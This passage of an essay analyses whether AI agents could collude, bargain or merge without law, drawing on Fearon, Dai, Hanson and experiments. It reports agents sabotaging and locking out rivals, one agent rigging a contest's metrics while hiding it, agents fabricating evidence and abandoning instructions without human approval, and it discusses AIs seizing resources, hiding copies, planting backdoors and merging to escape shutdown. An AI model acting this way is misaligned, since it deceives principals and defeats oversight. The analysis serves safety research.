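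Enforced penalties could punish honest firms by mistake. Two firms may specialise in different products because each is better at making one of them. A real marketplace has much less information about its sellers' costs than the experimenters had, so it could mistake this efficient specialisation for collusion.

### Would rewards for informers work?

Cartels are secret, so the best witnesses are often their members. Many countries therefore have leniency programmes, in which the first member to confess escapes the fine. Some countries also pay informers.

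Suppose a translation firm expects its cartel to bring in another $100,000 and would be fined $400,000 if someone exposed it. If the chance of exposure is q, staying silent is worth

(1 − q) × $100,000 − q × $400,000 = $100,000 − q × $500,000.

The firm neither gains nor loses money by confessing first, so it should stay silent if q is below 20% and confess if q is above 20%. At 10%, staying silent is worth $50,000, so only a larger reward would persuade the firm to confess. Leniency works largely by making cartel members afraid that another member will confess. If that fear raises q to 30%, for example, the firm should confess even without a reward.

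Leniency could work on firms that use agents. A firm can search every message its agent has sent, which is much easier than finding out what a sales manager said in private, and the prospect of leniency gives it a reason to look. If the agents signed their messages, the firm could also prove which key had signed an offer to hold the price at $90. However, a firm whose agent had merely watched public prices and followed them would have nothing to confess, so leniency would not help with these cases, which are the hardest to prosecute.

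Rewarding the agent itself is less likely to work, because today's agents may not care about money or prison. Developers could train agents to report collusion even when they get nothing in return, though the mixed results of written bans suggest that telling them to report it might not be enough.

Even agents that did respond to rewards might not fear that another would confess first. If three copies of one model form a cartel, each may expect the others to choose as it does, so a copy inclined to stay silent has little reason to expect a confession from the others. Different models would be less certain of each other. If each of three agents has a 30% chance of confessing and they decide independently, at least one confesses 66% of the time, compared with 30% for copies that always choose alike. Encouraging agents to inform is therefore one case where a mixture of models should help, provided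 the models do make this choice differently.

Rewards also encourage false reports. Even without a reward, agents on Microsoft's platform invented evidence to support an accusation against an innocent agent. A paid informer could even propose a cartel, collect signed replies and report everyone who agreed. Human authorities face this problem too, and some refuse immunity to a cartel's ringleader. That rule is harder to apply if the ringleader can propose the cartel under one name and report it under another.

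To persuade an AI with its own goals to inform on the others, people would have to offer a reward it wants and convince it that they would deliver. The AI would compare the reward with its expected share of what the group could take. If ten AIs had a 50% chance of seizing a resource and would share it equally, each could expect 5% of it, so a credible promise of 6% should persuade an AI that cares only about its expected share. Yudkowsky's objection also applies here, because the other nine could anticipate the offer and promise a larger share to whichever AI they thought most likely to accept it.

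## Bargaining and merger: whether AIs could do without institutions

Ten AIs that seized a resource together would still have to bargain over how to share it, and each would need some assurance that the others would keep the deal. Reputation, bonds and courts mostly help with the second problem, enforcement. Some writers think advanced AIs could handle both bargaining and enforcement without such institutions, by merging into a single AI.

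### Why rational parties fight

Countries also have no authority above them, so political scientists have studied this problem for a long time. Two rational sides should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning, because it spares them the losses of fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle of why they ever fail to reach one.

Suppose A and B both claim some computing capacity worth 10. If they fight, A has a 90% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 1 in the fight. A can expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from fighting, and B can expect 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A more than 8 and less than 10 to fighting. A split of 9 to 1, for example, leaves each better off by 1. The range of acceptable splits is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive fight would widen it.

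The 9-to-1 split doesn't need a court to enforce it as long as the odds of winning a fight stay the same, because A already holds 9 and would expect only 8 from fighting for the whole prize.

Fearon considers three reasons why rational sides might fight anyway: private information, the inability to make binding promises, and stakes that nobody can divide.

Private information can hide deals that both sides would accept. Suppose B has secret defences that reduce A's real chance of winning to 60%. B can now expect 3 from fighting, but A still believes its chance is 90% and offers at most 2. They fight, although a 6-to-4 split would have been better for both. B could tell A about its defences, but a weak B would make the same claim, and a demonstration might show A how to get around them. Fearon finds this problem in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Japan knew more than Russia did about how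 their forces compared. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims of strength, and revealing its plan of attack could have ruined the plan.

AIs might have a better way to share such facts. An inspector could examine B's defences, report only the odds, and delete everything else it had learned. Even then, A would learn from B's request for an inspection that there was something to look for.

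Researchers have begun to test how language models bargain when one side knows more. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer's agent knows how much demand it faces, while the seller's agent knows only the possible levels and considers them equally likely. In theory, rational agents should agree within two rounds. Because both sides get nothing if talks fail, the experiment can't show how agents bargain when one can threaten to take what they are bargaining over by force.

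### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that agree on all the facts can still fail to reach a deal if they can't commit to keeping it. Suppose A's chance of winning is 50% this year but will be 90% next year, after it upgrades its hardware. B can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting now. A offers B half of the capacity to keep the peace, but next year B will have nothing to gain from fighting, so A will be able to demand that half back. B therefore does better to attack now, even though both would prefer a lasting 5-to-5 split. In Fearon's account, the side growing weaker fears the peace terms it will have to accept later more than it fears a later attack.

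The stronger side can sometimes prevent this by giving up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were often expected to let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. AIs could become stronger much faster than countries do, so they might need to make such adjustments constantly.

An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. If whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, each side can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from a surprise attack. No split of 10 gives both sides at least 6. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter a first attack that would destroy the victim, because the victim couldn't retaliate. The advantage of striking first could matter a great deal for AIs that can attack each other's computers within seconds.

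Some stakes are also hard to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because the parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for instance, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

A and B could similarly roll a ten-sided die, with A taking the whole prize on nine of the ten numbers. If they both accept the result, A can expect 9 and B can expect 1. But if B wins the roll, A gets nothing by accepting the result and can expect 8 by fighting, so it fights. B then has only a 1% chance of keeping the prize, because it must win both the roll and the fight. The roll is worth nothing to B, so B has no reason to agree to it. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes should be seen as a commitment problem. In the die example, the two sides can divide the chance of winning, but they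 can't guarantee that the loser will accept the result.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's experiment with three instances of one model shows how current agents handle a stake that is hard to divide. The researchers told each instance to move the same program to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model they tested, watching the agents for four hours at a time.

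The researchers sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. In an ending by force, one agent locked the others out. In an ending by passivity, all but one agent gave up. In a truce, all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. Episodes in the fourth group never reached a settlement.

Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work while protecting its own. This was a problem of private information, because each agent knew its own instructions but didn't know that the others had been given conflicting ones. Agents that worked out that the instructions conflicted could stop retaliating. They often apologised in written notes, removed the harmful code they had installed, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

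Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. In some episodes, Mythos 5 first ended the conflict by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce, so the 98% doesn't measure how peaceful the episodes were. A more capable model can also lock its rivals out sooner, so greater ability doesn't by itself make an agent safer for other agents.

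In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which each would write its own version of the program and the one that performed best would stay. The agent working in the Rust language looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". In Anthropic's example, the Rust version won, and the other two agents gave up control of the program.

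The contest settled the dispute over the program, much as a lottery can settle a dispute over a throne, and the losers accepted the result without a court. This is evidence that capable agents can sometimes make and keep a deal by themselves. It is weaker evidence about independent systems, because all three agents had the same weights and may have found the same things fair. Many of the truces also relied on a human with authority over all three agents to settle the matter, and independent systems have no such person.

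The agents' principals might not have been pleased with the contest either, because the losing agents abandoned their instructions under an agreement that no human had approved. An importer, for example, would be unhappy to learn that its purchasing agent had given up a delivery date after losing a contest against the supplier's agent.

### Dai's argument for merger

If promises between separate AIs are unreliable, the AIs could merge instead. *trade or merge?*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), starts with two companies that could each gain from working together. If they trade, they have to haggle over terms and enforce contracts, and they lose some deals because one side is hiding something. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to make sure that managers and employees serve the new company instead of themselves, which leads to what economists call agency costs.

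Dai suggests that AIs could merge without these lasting agency costs. The argument, including its later extension to law, runs roughly as follows:

1. Two AIs can combine their goals into a single goal that gives some priority to each.
2. They can jointly build a successor that pursues the combined goal, and check it during construction.
3. They can transfer everything they have to the successor.
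4. This costs less than trading, because the AIs have to check the successor only once, whereas every trade brings new costs.
5. AIs will therefore tend to merge, perhaps until only one is left.
6. AIs that can merge don't need law to keep the peace among themselves.

Dai adds that minds unable to merge might rewrite themselves to pursue a shared goal. They would need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. This process might stop at two large groups, because no third party would be left to check them.

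### How to combine two goals

The simplest way to combine goals is a weighted sum. Suppose U₁ is a number that measures how well an outcome serves A's goal, and U₂ does the same for B's. The successor then tries to make

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

as large as possible, where w₁ and w₂ are the priorities that the two sides have agreed on. (These have nothing to do with the weights of a model.)

Choosing the priorities is hard because the two scales have no common unit, so A could double its influence by doubling all its numbers. A small difference in priority can also give one side everything. Suppose A and B each value every additional unit of computing capacity equally, and they give A a priority of 0.9 and B a priority of 0.1. The successor gains 0.9 for each unit it uses for A's goal and 0.1 for each unit it uses for B's, so it devotes everything to A's. B would get nothing even if the priorities were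 0.51 and 0.49. The two sides could avoid this by drawing the priorities by lot, so that B has a 10% chance of getting everything. If B won, A couldn't go back on the result, as the loser of an ordinary lottery might, because it would already have handed over its resources.

Different beliefs complicate matters further. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two parties, such as two countries or a couple buying a household robot, who want one machine to act for both. Critch asks which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

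Suppose the successor has 10 units of capacity to spend, and will find out tomorrow whether a new chip works. A thinks there is an 80% chance that it works, and B thinks there is a 20% chance. They could agree on 5 units each, or they could agree that A gets all 10 if the chip works and B gets all 10 if it doesn't. Each side expects 8 units from the bet by its own estimate, so both prefer it to the even split.

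Critch proves that under every Pareto optimal policy, the machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party's goal. It must also shift priority over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. If A and B start with equal priorities and the chip works, the machine multiplies A's priority by 0.8 and B's by 0.2, so A's becomes four times as large as B's. Both parties would expect to do worse under a fixed weighted sum, which leaves out this adjustment.

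A party that keeps predicting badly could therefore lose nearly all its influence. It would probably then want to cancel the deal, but a merger is designed to prevent that.

Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Fearon cites an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimates. If that is right, AIs that pooled everything they knew before merging would have few disagreements left to bet on. Real AIs with different training might still reach different estimates from the same evidence.

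### Building a successor under mutual watch

Joint construction could work in four steps:

1. The two AIs agree on a design, including what the successor will do if one side backs out.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They transfer their resources to it gradually.
4. They shut down.

An AI that reads another's code may be shown code that isn't what the other actually runs. Dai argues that checking a new AI during construction should be much easier than finding out what an existing one is running, since both sides can watch every step. Transferring resources to the new AI gradually also limits what either side can gain by cheating. If each hands over a tenth of its resources at a time, the side that moves first risks only that tenth. Once the new AI holds most of the resources, it may be strong enough to collect the rest.

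However, watching the construction doesn't show what the finished successor will do. If the successor is a neural network, the two sides may not understand it well enough to confirm that it pursues the combined goal. One side could also plant a backdoor. Tampering with the random numbers used in training, as described earlier, would be harder if the training combined random numbers from both sides. But one side could still hide a backdoor another way, such as in the training data it supplied.

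Shutting down is also hard to verify. A person who joins a merged company can't leave a copy of themselves outside it, but an AI could keep one on a rented server with some money in reserve. To rule this out, the other side would need to know about every computer the AI had ever used.

### Hanson's case for shared law

If AIs can do without law, people might lose its protection too. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Robin Hanson compares living among very capable AIs to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree with few skills to sell needs the locals to respect property, but doesn't need them to share the retiree's values. Hanson argues that if AIs use the same law among themselves as they use with people, people could live comfortably on their savings.

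Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that people already live at peace with foreigners who have different values. Trade, contracts and treaties make this possible, and they depend more on commitments and monitoring than on sympathy. Hanson recommends that people and AIs live intermingled and share institutions, so that alliances of common interest include members of both groups.

Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, replies that AIs that can merge would have no reason to use law among themselves, let alone the same law that protects people. Working to preserve legal institutions for their sake would then probably be futile.

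The two positions are partly compatible, but Hanson's argument depends on AIs needing law for their own disputes, and Dai denies that they will. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk* quotes Hanson as calling it implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally combine into one system. He has also argued that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

Anthropic's game-building experiment supports Hanson on this last point. Copies of the older models shared weights and a task but still abandoned much of their work because their changes conflicted. A successor AI would probably run many instances too, and they would need rules for dividing work and settling conflicts, though perhaps not courts.

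AIs could also stop needing law without merging. The abstract of the University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) argues that law is valuable because people have limited memories, show favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limits have less reason to value it. But the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue had trouble coordinating, so the argument doesn't yet apply to current AI.

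### Whether AIs have goals that can be merged

A weighted sum requires each AI to have a goal that a successor can measure. One reader of Dai's post objected that an AI may behave as if it were maximising something without having an explicit statement of what that is. The goal might be inside a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down.

Dai replied that the AIs wouldn't have to write it down. They would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some AIs couldn't do this, others whose goals were easier to isolate could merge and outcompete them.

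Nobody can currently isolate a complete goal in a large language model, and it isn't clear that such a model has one. Dai's reply is therefore a prediction about future designs, and competition may not favour separable goals as strongly as Dai expects. A design that is easier to merge could also be worse at other tasks.

The same reader pointed out that AIs might find coordination harder than people do. An AI that breaks a promise could copy itself to another country, whereas a person has a body and can't hide from the authorities as easily. AIs could also have a much wider range of goals and ways of thinking, which would make it harder for them to predict one another. Dai answered that developers can explore far more kinds of mind than evolution has, and that some of these will be much better at coordinating than people are. Developers would have a reason to look for them because coordination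 brings a competitive advantage.

That doesn't fully settle the question, because cheating can also bring an advantage. Evolution has produced many animals that benefit from others' cooperation and give nothing back. Dai means cooperation with a way to ensure it is mutual, but merger was supposed to solve the problem of finding one.

Merger could also conflict with human control. Many safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or shut them down. Dai argues that an AI which people can shut down couldn't merge with one that they can't, since the second would have no reason to accept an off switch on their joint successor. If merging is a large advantage, corrigible AIs will be at a disadvantage. A simpler reason for the translation firm not to let its agent merge with the importer's is that it would lose control of the agent. If the two firms did agree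 to a merger, they would need a contract setting out who owned the successor and who was liable for its mistakes. So when agents act for principals, merging them would leave the principals needing law even if the agents no longer did.

### Whether coordination will improve gradually

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that if AIs do eventually become able to merge, they will do so gradually. The ability to coordinate is a matter of degree, and he expects some AIs to be better at it than others as it grows. People would see control becoming more concentrated and could respond before the harm became extreme.

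Barnett also expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do. If so, people would never face a perfectly united group of AIs while still in charge. In the meantime, law would remain useful even to powerful AIs, because they would usually lose less by working within it than by fighting. A group whose members coordinate especially well doesn't have to overthrow the legal system, any more than a close-knit company does.

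One reply is that gradual growth doesn't rule out AIs eventually acting as a single agent, and Barnett accepts that. The disagreement is about what happens before then. A gradual change gives people warning only if somebody measures it, and they can respond only if they can still bear the losses. People whose economy relied on thousands of cooperating agents might be unwilling to slow them down. AIs could also do great harm without cooperating perfectly, as the European colonial powers did.

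### Treaties, federations and company mergers

People have several ways to combine separate powers, and they differ in how much independence each party keeps.

| Arrangement | What happens to the parties | What keeps the deal in place | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | both remain, with their own forces | inspections and the threat of retaliation | a party that grows stronger demands better terms |
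| Federation | both remain but give some powers to a common government | shared courts, taxes and an army | a member keeps enough strength to leave |
| Company merger | one company replaces two | company law and employment contracts | managers and employees pursue their own interests |
| AI merger | a successor replaces both | the successor controls all the resources | a hidden flaw, or a copy that one side left outside |

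Treaties are the most exposed to the commitment problem. Before the First World War, Austria and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would interfere more in the Balkans. Fearon observes that Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid being attacked, but everyone knew that nobody could hold it to that promise later.

A federation creates a power above its members, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. The American states set up a federal government with its own courts and the power to raise an army, yet eleven of them seceded in 1860 and 1861 and fought a four-year war. AIs that didn't want to disappear into a successor could similarly give a jointly built AI just enough power to enforce their agreements, while keeping their own goals and most of their property. This would require less trust than a full merger, because neither side would have to combine its goals with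 the other's, but it would amount to building a court.

Company mergers, which look like the closest parallel, depend heavily on the institutions that Dai thinks AIs could abandon. Courts enforce the transfer of assets, and regulators can block a merger that would harm customers. The two companies' shareholders remain separate people after the merger and can sue if they were misled. The AIs in Dai's argument would have to check everything themselves before shutting down, because neither would exist afterwards to object.

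### Which premises experiments can test

Researchers can already test parts of the first premise. They can check whether a model makes consistent choices across many situations, and whether a new model trained on a weighted sum of two models' goals acts in ways both would accept. They can also vary who knows what, how quickly the parties' strength changes and whether anyone enforces a deal, to see whether agents fail to agree under the conditions Fearon describes. Researchers could start by repeating Anthropic's experiment with models from three different developers and no human to appeal to.

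Claims about cost are much harder to test. The cost of law is at least partly visible in fees, delays and unpaid judgments, but nobody knows what it would cost to verify a successor, because nobody can yet do it for a large model. The prediction that AIs would keep merging until one remained depends on that cost and on how AIs far more capable than today's would behave.

Researchers could test the second premise now by having two teams jointly train a small neural network for an agreed goal, while each team secretly tries to make it favour its own side. Each team would then search the finished network for the other's changes. If the teams regularly missed them, even with full access to the weights and a record of the whole training run, watching the construction wouldn't be enough to make a merger safe.
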